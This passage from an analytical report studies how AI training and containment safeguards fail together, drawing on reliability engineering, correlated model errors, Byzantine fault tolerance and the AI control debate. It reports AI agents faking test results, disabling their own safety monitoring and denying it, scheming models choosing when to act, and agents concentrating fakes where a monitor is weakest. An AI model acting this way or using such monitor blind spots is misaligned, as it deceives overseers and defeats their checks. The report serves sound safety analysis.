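| Three programs with a vote, if they failed independently | about 1.5 |

The last row uses the formula for a vote of three, which for small p is roughly 3p². Voting cut failures about seventeenfold, a worthwhile gain, but it would have cut them nearly five-hundredfold if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Results also varied widely around the averages. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

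The students had not copied each other. All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities, and one participant with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that caused failures on the same inputs as the faults of a student with none. Many of the faults looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Knight and Leveson eventually traced the shared failures to what the programs had to compute for those inputs, rather than to any particular faulty statement.

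Their most persistent critic was Algirdas Avižienis, the first author of the 2004 taxonomy and a founder of N-version programming. He and former students argued that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" with classroom programmers, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In his group's own study, six versions of a flight control program had 82 faults before acceptance, of which only one pair was identical. The critics also thought that the experiment's six-page specification gave the programmers too little scope to differ, whereas their own specification was 64 pages long.

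Knight and Leveson reply that a vote breaks down when programs fail on the same input, whether or not the faults are identical. They could find no sign that the other study had tested for this. The longer specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the programs more alike. A NASA experiment, whose team included a former student of Avižienis, developed twenty programs by a method close to the one he recommended, and it also found that the programs did not fail independently. Knight and Leveson were right that engineers cannot assume independence, but nobody had run a controlled comparison of development methods, so the effect of a better process remained unknown.

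Another objection matters more for AI than Knight and Leveson allow. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if the failing programs agree with each other. If their wrong answers differ, the system can detect this and produce no output. Knight and Leveson reply that producing no output is also a failure, which is true of missile defence or an aircraft in flight. But a shop can wait for its shipping routine, so having no output is safe there and only matching errors do harm.

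### Why independent teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained how programs can fail together even when their authors have no contact at all. In their model, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini present it, θ(x) is the probability that a program fails on input x, if someone picks it at random from all the programs that teams might write. Two isolated teams amount to two independent picks, so both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows which input will come next. Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur, gives

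P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The first term is the value if the safeguards failed independently. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the shop's orders are hard, say because they cross a customs border, and that half of all teams would get each of these wrong. Every team gets the other orders right. One program then fails on 0.5 per cent of orders. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.005² of orders, or one in 40,000. They actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.5², or one in 400, which is 100 times as many. This is because the first program fails only on hard orders, and on those the second has an even chance of failing too.

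A majority vote of three programs would not help this shop. On a hard order, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3(0.5)² − 2(0.5)³ = 0.5, the same as for one program. If eight teams in ten got each hard order wrong, the vote would be wrong on about nine in ten hard orders, and adding voters would raise that share.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that have to use different methods, A and B, so that what is hard for one need not be hard for the other:

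P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative, in which case the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent. If customs orders defeat only method A and oversized parcels defeat only method B, the two never fail together. But it is hard to find out whether the covariance is negative, because estimating θ takes many programs for the same task, which few projects can afford. Engineers therefore cannot simply argue that two systems that each fail once in a thousand times will fail together once in a million. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure how often the pair fails.

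### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Coding agents have made such measurements much cheaper. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the specification from the 1980s to five agent systems running 23 models, and had each model write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests, and 27 of those handled a million further inputs without error. The other 21 failed together more often than chance would explain. There were 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

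Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain a long, flat triangle. Several agents made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages. Geometry had also been prominent among the students' coincident faults.

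Voting among three programs cut the average from 387 failures per million inputs to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been about 0.3. Much of the threefold gain is due to one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures make up more than half of the single-program average. Without it, that average would be about 173. Ron and colleagues still consider the method useful. It is a good defence against one unusually bad program, but a poor one against a mistake that many programs share.

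*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested programs written by twelve models for 224 smaller problems. Taking a vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the expected gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt, so an operator gains little by giving a second copy of the same model different instructions.

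*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern outside code, comparing 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time when both were wrong, so a customer using both would have gained almost no diversity.

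Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore used a measure of the form

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Across 130 models, κ rose with capability. Hard questions did not seem to explain much of the trend, since similarity was only slightly higher on them. If the trend continues, developers will rely more on AI reviewers just as those reviewers become more likely to share the mistakes they are meant to catch.

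We still can't tell how often a whole set of safeguards fails from how often each pair agrees. For example, we can compare two sets of three safeguards, A, B and C, when four kinds of case are equally common.

| Kind of case | Failures in the first set | Failures in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both sets, each safeguard fails in half the cases, and each pair fails together in a quarter. But the safeguards in the first set never all fail at once, while those in the second all fail in a quarter of cases. Testing the safeguards one or two at a time could not reveal this difference.

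*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures the gap for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicts only about 2 per cent. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few cases, but the prediction was too low, which is the dangerous direction.

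### Votes and vetoes

If errors are correlated, adding voters eventually stops helping. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the limit for a simple statistical model in which each voter errs with probability p and the voters' underlying tendencies to err have correlation ρ. As the number of voters grows, the error rate of the vote approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. For p = 5 per cent and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 1 per cent, however many models vote.

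Models voting together can even do worse than the best of them alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models voting together scored 84.3 per cent, while the best model alone scored 90.5 per cent. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that interpret images, traces some losses of this kind to families of related models that made the same errors and outvoted the best model when it was right. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten three-judge panels that could be formed from five leading small models, and the best panel beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

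Even so, at least one recent voting scheme for agents assumes independence. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, split a job into small steps, have several models do each step, and choose the commonest answer. They report that up to thirteen voters, each wrong 5 per cent of the time, make 3.4 errors per million steps. But they also report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families, and their formula for correlated voters is

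error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × independent error rate + ρp.

With ρ = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. This bound is pessimistic because it treats all dependence as voters erring in unison, and the true rate could be much lower. But it does not support the claim of 3.4 errors per million. Patel and colleagues conclude that eleven voters could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. By this formula, thirteen voters could tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005 and still meet their target, and eleven would miss it even with no correlation. They concede that voting cannot correct a bias that every agent shares.

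Most containment relies on vetoes rather than majority votes. In a reactor with two protection channels, either channel can trigger a shutdown, and a sandbox can block an action that the monitor has approved. Such a system fails only if every safeguard misses the problem. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions about Colombian law, so a wrong answer that needed unanimous approval could have got through on at most 1.6 per cent of them. The disappointing results for majority votes therefore understate what layered safeguards can achieve. However, a veto also blocks a correct answer whenever a single model gets it wrong, which causes more false alarms.

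### Models that check models

A reviewer tends to approve an agent's mistake if it would have made the same mistake itself. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves.

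Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which needed no judge (51 per cent, against 41 for the smaller Qwen model).

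For the operator of the coding agent, this changes the arithmetic of review. Suppose again that the agent produces 10,000 fakes in a year and the reviewer catches 99 per cent, so that 100 get through. Now suppose that 5 per cent of the fakes exploit a blind spot that the reviewer shares, and the reviewer misses all of those. The number that gets through is

500 + 0.01 × 9,500 = 595,

almost six times as many. Testing the reviewer with planted fakes would reveal this only if some of them exploited the same blind spot.

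The evidence on correlated errors doesn't establish how large that share is. The models in these studies were trying to answer correctly, whereas a model that fakes a result has a disposition to fake as well as a gap in knowledge. A reviewer can also recognise three hard-coded shipping charges without being able to write the routine. The results apply more directly where reviewing takes the same knowledge as doing the work, as with the geometrical mistake. Goel and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to others without also making it less capable.

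### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai looked for weaknesses shared by seven alignment training methods. This report has already mentioned five of them: human feedback, AI feedback, training by weaker supervisors, debate and iterated amplification. The sixth, representation engineering, finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens those patterns. The seventh, Scientist AI, is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

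They asked whether each technique might fail under seven conditions. One is that developers are unwilling to accept its safety tax, the money, speed or capability they give up by using it. Another is collusion, in which AI systems cooperate to defeat a check. In the table, "yes" means the technique is vulnerable.

| Technique | Safety tax too high | Extreme or sudden progress | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking as hard as doing | Dangerous generalisation |
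|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weaker supervisors | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
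| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three cheap techniques that rely on feedback share nearly all their weaknesses, because they all adjust an already trained model in much the same way and depend on someone recognising good answers. Using all three therefore adds less protection than three independent safeguards would. The techniques that share the fewest weaknesses with them are expensive, so companies in a race are unlikely to adopt them. Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because each avoids most of the other's weaknesses. However, both are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, and nobody has shown that they work together in practice.

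The table records judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Some entries are doubtful. The table rates iterated amplification as avoiding deception and collusion, but according to the accompanying text, systems working on separate subtasks may be prone to both. The favourable entry for representation engineering under emergent misalignment depends on stable internal signatures, whose existence researchers dispute. In terms of Eckhardt and Lee's model, the table suggests under which conditions θ is above zero for several techniques at once, but not how high θ is or how often those conditions arise.

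Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and safety evaluations. They consider these promising additions precisely because they differ so much from training.

### What training and containment have in common

Containment adds less protection if it fails in the same cases as training. Some of Dung and Mai's conditions clearly threaten both. If checking a task is as hard as doing it, the raters in training and the monitor during deployment will miss the same subtly faked work. Sudden progress could leave both unable to follow the agent's work, and a company that skimps on careful training may also skimp on slow human review. Early deception, however, can defeat training while leaving a sandbox intact, although a deceptive model might wait for a good opportunity to act.

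A spending limit or a blocked network connection shares fewer of these weaknesses, because it works without anyone judging the quality of the agent's output. An AI monitor shares more of them, particularly if it and the agent are built on the same base model.

Using the same judge for training and monitoring is worse still. Suppose a judge recognises 95 per cent of an agent's fakes, and training against it eliminates exactly those. Fakes fall twentyfold, but if the developer then uses the same judge as the monitor, it will catch none of the remaining fakes, because training has left only those it can't recognise. Together the two safeguards stop 95 per cent of the original fakes, whereas two independent safeguards that each stopped 95 per cent would together stop 99.75 per cent.

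Safeguards can also fail together because of a cause outside any model. The misconfiguration in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises opened the sandbox and made the models' instructions false, so the models misunderstood their situation just when their restraint mattered most.

Engineers try to avoid such links by giving subsystems different inputs and operating principles, an approach called functional diversity. Littlewood and colleagues cite aircraft that estimate speed or altitude with instruments based on different physical principles. The shop could compare its monthly income from shipping charges with the carrier's invoices. This check would be slow and miss small errors, but it would not depend on any model's reading of the code.

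Keeping teams apart is a less reliable way to make safeguards diverse. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because this would have required restricting communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Isolated teams given the same wrong requirements can all build safeguards against the wrong thing.

None of these studies measures how often a trained model misbehaves at the same time as its containment fails. A developer could measure this by running the model and its safeguards together, but showing that fewer than one task in a million ends in an undetected fake would take about three million trials without one. Without such a measurement, the developer can safely claim only that the combination fails no more often than the more reliable of the two does alone.

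## Deliberate faults and growing capability

Testing a model together with its safeguards three million times would show how often both fail at once by accident. It would show much less about a model that chooses when to misbehave, because the model could work honestly in every trial and then fake a result in its next task. Models can often tell when they are being tested, so this is already a practical problem.

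### A fault that nobody planted

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, including whether the people responsible meant harm. These give 256 possible combinations, 31 of which they consider likely. A fault is malicious if a person introduces it to disrupt the service, obtain confidential information or improperly modify the system. Examples include viruses, logic bombs and an administrator's attempt to exceed the access that the job allows.

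If an attacker slips documents into the coding agent's training data so that it will sabotage one particular shop, that is a malicious fault, which the taxonomy includes. Scheming that arises by accident in training has no clear category. Nobody meant harm, so by origin it belongs with ordinary programming mistakes, but in use the model acts like a corrupt insider, which Avižienis and colleagues give as an example of an intruder.

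"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" (2004) defines intruders to include "humans and other systems", which suggests a way to classify scheming. The disposition to scheme would be an accidental development fault in the model, and each hostile act that results from it would be a malicious fault for the rest of the service. The paper also raises the possibility that some future challenges might appear as emergent properties, like those of HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

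An engineer can use this description without deciding whether a model has intentions in the human sense, because the design depends on whether the safeguards affect when the fault becomes active. The coding agent's ordinary tendency to fake results becomes active when a task is hard and the tests are visible, whether or not anyone is checking. A deliberate fault becomes active when a check is likely to miss it, or acts on the check itself. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while doing their tasks, and that one then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A monitor has to withstand such behaviour whether it comes from a hidden aim or mere persistence.

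### Average and worst-case coverage

Suppose the agent's work falls into 100 equally common kinds of task. The reviewer catches 99.9 per cent of fakes in 99 of them but only 10 per cent in the last, perhaps because it involves an obscure tax rule. Its average coverage is

(99 × 0.999 + 0.10) / 100 ≈ 0.99.

If 10,000 fakes fall evenly across the tasks by accident, about 100 get through. If the agent knows about the weak spot and puts all its fakes there, 9,000 get through, which is 90 times as many, even though the reviewer and its average coverage are the same. An agent with only a rough idea of the weak spot would get somewhere between 100 and 9,000 through.

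The operator should therefore allocate review time according to the kind of fault it expects. Suppose it moves effort to the obscure tax rule, so that coverage there rises to 95 per cent while coverage everywhere else falls to 98 per cent. Accidental fakes would then get through about 203 times in 10,000, twice as often as before, but an agent that targets the weakest spot would get only 500 in 10,000 through instead of 9,000. A company that worries mostly about accidental faults would be right to refuse this change.

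Fault injection is also much weaker evidence when faults are deliberate. Catching all of 300 planted fakes shows that the reviewer misses fewer than one in a hundred fakes of that kind, but a deliberate faker may choose another kind because nobody planted it. Testers can play the opponent and look for the worst case, but they can only test the best attack they find, and a more capable system might find a better one.

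Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), describe a safeguard that works well against accidents but not against an opponent. A processor signs its messages so that others can tell who sent them. The message is a number M, the secret key is an odd number K, and the signature is the remainder after dividing M × K by a fixed power of two, P. If P is 2³², a broken processor that puts out random numbers will produce the right signature about once in four billion attempts. But an intelligent forger who sees a single signed message can often calculate the key. With P = 16, anyone who sees the message 3 with the signature 15 can work out that K is 5. Lamport and colleagues offer the method only for random malfunctions, and refer the reader to cryptography for protection against what they call "malicious intelligence".

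In one respect a deliberate fault is easier to contain than an accidental one. A plan to do serious harm may take many steps, and the operator has to catch only one of them. If the plan needs ten forbidden actions and the monitor has a 30 per cent chance of catching each, the probability that all ten go unnoticed is

0.7^10 ≈ 0.03.

Even with a weak monitor, an operator who withdraws the model the first time it is caught would stop a harmful ten-step plan 97 times in 100. This depends on the operator recognising the caught action as part of a plan and not as another bug. It also assumes that the model can't choose ten actions that the monitor handles badly, or find a harmful plan with only one step.

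Avižienis and colleagues wrote in 2004 that experts considered it infeasible to evaluate security against intentional faults, or thought the results meaningless, because such evaluation had no widely accepted basis in probability theory. Instead, some engineers grade the development process, and others specify how many faults of which types the system must survive. An aerospace specification may require a system to keep working after a first failure and to fail safely after a second, with no estimate of how likely either failure is. Counting faults suits deliberate ones because it doesn't require a probability that nobody can estimate.

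### Intrusion tolerance

Cryptography and firewalls, the traditional protections against intruders, are meant to keep them out. *An Architecture for an Adaptive Intrusion-Tolerant Server*, from a project sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, describes "bulletproof" systems as unattainable because even very expensive systems still contain faults. It applies the reasoning behind fault tolerance to intruders, proposing a server that diagnoses and repairs itself while it continues to serve legitimate clients, perhaps less well, even with an intruder inside.

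Avižienis and colleagues mention a technique that fragments and disperses information. A system cuts a confidential file into pieces and stores them at different sites, so an intruder who captures one site gets nothing usable. The shop could divide authority in the same way. The coding agent might have the right to propose a new shipping routine, while a conventional program has the right to install it but needs a key that only a manager holds. Then the agent could not change what customers pay on its own.

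The technique works best when capturing one part doesn't make it easier to capture the next. That is plausible for servers with different operating systems and administrators, but much less so if one model writes the code, reviews it and drafts the summary that the manager reads before approving the code.

Classical intrusion tolerance also assumes that the service is sound and that the intruder is an outsider the system can eventually remove, whereas a scheming model is itself the component that does the work. The shop can cut off its agent and go back to the old routine, but it then loses the agent's service. Intrusion tolerance therefore protects a suspect model's surroundings better than it protects the quality of the model's work.

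### Generals and traitors

A Byzantine failure is one that looks different to different observers. Lamport and colleagues describe the problem through a story about the generals of a besieging army, some of whom may be traitors. A commander sends each lieutenant an order to attack or retreat. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order the commander sent.

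If one of three generals is a traitor, no procedure can guarantee both that loyal lieutenants act alike and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the second reports having heard "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying, or the commander gave them different orders. The first lieutenant can't tell which, and has to attack because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who did hear "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore always make two loyal lieutenants act differently.

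A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order as received, then follows the majority of the three versions, with retreat as the default if there is no majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions against one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal, so they compare the same three versions and reach the same decision. In general, N components can survive f that misbehave arbitrarily only if

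N ≥ 3f + 1.

The proof for larger numbers reduces to the case of three generals. If 3f generals could cope with f traitors, each of three generals could simulate f of them, and the three could then cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

This is a much stronger guarantee than an average. It holds however the traitors behave, even if they are cunning and work together. But the number of messages grows quickly with f, and Lamport and colleagues say that only assumptions about how components fail can reduce it. The guarantee also no longer applies if there are more than f traitors, the number the design allows for.

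### Why copies of one model defeat the bound

An operator might run four copies of the coding agent and expect the system to tolerate one traitor, since tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 components. This helps if the copies fail at random, because a stray error in one is unlikely to occur in another at the same moment. But if the fault is a disposition, every copy has it, so either none of the four is a traitor or all of them are. Adding more copies of a misaligned model doesn't help, because each is another traitor, and tolerating N traitors would take at least 3N + 1 components.

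The copies have the same disposition and see the same task, so even without communicating they are likely to reach the same judgement about whether this is a good moment to act.

Buying from several developers helps less than one might expect. Suppose each model on the market has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned in the relevant way, independently of the others. The table shows the probability that four modules contain more than one traitor, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

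| Four modules | Guarantee lapses if | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one model | The model is misaligned | 10% |
| Two copies each of two models | Either model is misaligned | 19% |
| Four different models | At least two are misaligned | 5.2% |

Two pairs are worse than four copies of one model, because one misaligned pair is enough to exceed the limit. Four different models only halve the risk. They would do far better if each model had only a 1 per cent chance of being misaligned, since the guarantee would then lapse about six times in 10,000. So the scheme adds little unless alignment training already works well. These figures also assume that models become misaligned independently, but models from different developers often share errors. If they share dispositions to a similar degree, the risk is higher than the last row shows.

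deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose this kind of design for AI systems. Several modules receive the same input, each suggests an answer or action, and the system acts only on what a sufficiently large group supports. They would use four modules to survive one fault, with different designs, training data and suppliers where possible, though they also allow identical copies. They cite the Space Shuttle, which flew with four computers running the same software and a fifth running independently written software as a backup.

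The paper acknowledges that its guarantee no longer holds if one design flaw can affect more than f modules at once, and that modules whose majority shares a flawed objective could "consistently agree on a bad decision". It therefore presents the approach as a complement to alignment. But this means the guarantee fails in one of the most worrying cases, in which a whole generation of similar models has the same bad disposition.

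For five modules with one possible traitor, deVadoss and Artzt suggest acting once three or four agree, but three is too few. Two groups of three may share only one module, and if that module is the traitor, it can back a different action in each group. Two groups of four share at least three modules, of which at least two are honest.

An operator may not need a fourth module to tolerate one traitor. The bound of 3f + 1 applies to components that can give different answers to different recipients. If a simple, trusted program collects every answer and shows everyone the same record, that can't happen, and three modules are enough to outvote one traitor. Lamport and colleagues also show that with unforgeable signatures, loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. It is harder to ensure that honest modules give the same answer to the same question, and honest language models often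 don't.

Modules can also agree on a wrong answer. In one example from deVadoss and Artzt, four of a car's five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag and the fifth classifies it as a person, so the car drives on. If only the fifth module has a working sensor, the vote has overruled the correct warning. An operator who fears catastrophe would usually prefer to let any one module stop the car.

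The idea is most promising where the modules are truly different and choose from a short list of actions. deVadoss and Artzt suggest putting a simpler rule-based system beside the neural networks. A spending rule and a language model, for example, are unlikely to share a hidden aim.

### The first critical try

Most of these methods assume that people can build safeguards roughly equal to the systems they contain. Some researchers expect this assumption to fail. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make this argument at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

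The argument has three premises. Above some level of capability, a misaligned system could defeat whatever contains it. Its success would be irreversible, so nobody could learn from the failure and try again. Developers can't find out beforehand whether their alignment methods work above that level, because they can only test them safely below it. If all three hold, containment is useful for a while at best, and the outcome depends on whether the model's disposition is right when containment fails.

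The first premise is more plausible for some safeguards than for others. Unplugging a network cable works just as well on a smarter system. But developers build capable systems to use what they produce, and every use opens a channel to people who read the output, run the code or follow the advice. Complete isolation would make the system safe but useless, so the premise only requires that a system can get past the barriers its owners are willing to accept.

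Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve for repair. Avižienis and colleagues give the deep space probe as an example of a closed system, where nobody can practically remove hardware faults during use. Since only tolerance remains after launch, an engineer might take the comparison as a reason for more backups, and it does favour containment when the fault is accidental. It counts against containment when the fault is deliberate, because a system with such a fault might look for ways to disable its backups, which a probe doesn't do.

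The third premise is the easiest to dispute. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the first dangerous one will closely resemble a model that developers have already studied under containment, and much of what they learned may carry over. A defender of the argument can answer that a scheming model has no reason to act before it can succeed, so its good behaviour below the threshold is weak evidence of what it would do above it. This answer holds only if the model is already scheming, because good behaviour just below the threshold is evidence of behaviour just above it when a model has only accidental faults.

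### Wentworth's objection and the replies

AI control research develops containment designed to hold even if a model deliberately tries to defeat it. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth (2025) argues that the field focuses on the wrong systems and the wrong fault. Wentworth's simplified story begins with early transformative AI, roughly as capable as people, followed by far more dangerous superintelligence. The early systems matter mainly because developers will use them to work out how to align the later ones.

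On this view, the most likely disaster begins when an early system, without scheming, produces alignment research that looks fine but is wrong, which Wentworth calls "slop". The laboratory believes it has solved the problem and builds a superintelligence that it can't control. In dependability terms, this is the oracle problem again. The fault is accidental, so a monitor that looks for hostile acts wouldn't flag it. Similarly, the shop could guard its servers perfectly against a malicious agent and still install a faulty shipping routine written by an honest one.

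A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the second stage. If a is the risk of catastrophe in the first stage and b the risk in the second, the probability of surviving both is

(1 − a)(1 − b).

In one reply to Wentworth, a (the risk from early systems) is 10 per cent and b (the risk from superintelligence) is 99 per cent. The chance of survival is then 0.9 per cent, and perfect containment of the early systems would raise it only to 1 per cent. If b were 30 per cent, the same containment would raise it from 63 to 70 per cent. Wentworth's conclusion therefore follows most clearly for people who are already very pessimistic about superintelligence.

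It also requires b to stay the same whatever happens in the first stage, which advocates reject. Buck Shlegeris, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that the field includes getting useful research out of models that scheme against their developers. If that research cut b from 99 to 90 per cent, the chance of survival would rise tenfold, to 9 per cent, even with no change in a. Shlegeris also thinks that stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research deserves at least a fifth of safety research.

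Wentworth argues against the hope for useful research on the grounds that containment can make a model hand over its work but can't make the work good. Comments under the essay add that alignment research may be especially prone to slop because it is hard to check, so training can favour answers that appeal to evaluators' biases. The weak point is the assumption that alignment research can't be broken into parts that people can check. Some of it can, such as finding planted faults in a model. It remains unclear whether the parts that matter most for superintelligence can be checked this way.

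Even advocates of containment expect that containing "wildly superintelligent" AI without relying on alignment will be impossible, because their methods require that the trusted people and weaker models watching a system not be too far behind it in capability. They intend containment to last for a limited time. In one version of the plan, developers use contained systems to produce trustworthy ones that are able to replace all human safety researchers but aren't yet superintelligent, then hand them the rest of the problem.

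The handover is the weakest step in this plan. Someone has to establish that the successors are trustworthy, and good behaviour under containment is poor evidence of that because a scheming model also has good reason to behave well while contained. The plan postpones the need for correct dispositions and gives developers more labour to achieve them, but it doesn't remove the need.

Critics also point out that the same labour would speed up research on capabilities. Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to any measure that widens developers' options early on. That is true, but it doesn't show that alignment would gain more than capabilities. Advocates say that laboratories should be very wary of building wildly superintelligent systems at all. Catching a model in a hostile act might help persuade laboratories of this, though one participant feared that preventing small disasters would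 leave people too relaxed about a large one.

Eight months later Wentworth wrote that the exchange had identified the main disagreement without resolving it. Wentworth expects scheming in early systems to be unlikely or easy to fix, compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris doesn't. Neither had yet argued the point in detail.

### How long containment has to hold

If containment only has to last until alignment research is done, its success depends on how fast capability and that research advance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best public evidence about capability. After eleven weeks with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would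 not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warns similarly about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

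Faster progress is not necessarily bad for a plan based on containment. Suppose that the risk of a breach starts at 0.1 per cent a month and doubles every d months as models improve, and that alignment research needs T months. The probability of at least one breach in that time is

1 − e^(−H), where H = 0.001 × d × (2^(T/d) − 1) / ln 2.

| Case | Risk doubles every | Alignment research takes | Chance of a breach |
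|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 4 months | 24 months | 30% |
| Capability advances twice as fast | 2 months | 24 months | Almost 100% |
| Both advance twice as fast | 2 months | 12 months | 17% |

The last case is better than the first because the risk reaches the same peak but lasts half as long. The starting risk and the doubling times are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them. The plan fails when capability improves faster than alignment.

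METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, the kind that Wentworth's side of the argument expects AI to do best. If alignment research is harder to specify and check, it will speed up less, and the second row will be more accurate than the third. The finding therefore strengthens the case that containment will work only for a short time, but it doesn't establish that alignment research will fail to keep up.

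A developer also has to notice when its safeguards are going out of date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review in November, nearly four months later, and in that time the monthly risk in the last two rows of the table would have almost quadrupled.

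## How each approach helps or harms the other

An engineer who hasn't measured how often two safeguards fail together can normally claim only that the pair is as reliable as the better of the two. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found an exception when one safeguard is so simple that it may have no faults. The engineer can then multiply two small probabilities, the failure rate of the other safeguard and the probability that the simple one has any faults.

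The problem arose at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that all of it was correct, so the requirement allowed the system to fail on at most one in 1,000 occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, and its design is simple enough that it may contain no faults.

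### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

Here, A is the complicated system and B is the simple one. A's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. B is perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however many demands it receives. B's probability of not being perfect (pnp) is the chance that it has any dangerous fault, even one that would rarely cause a failure.

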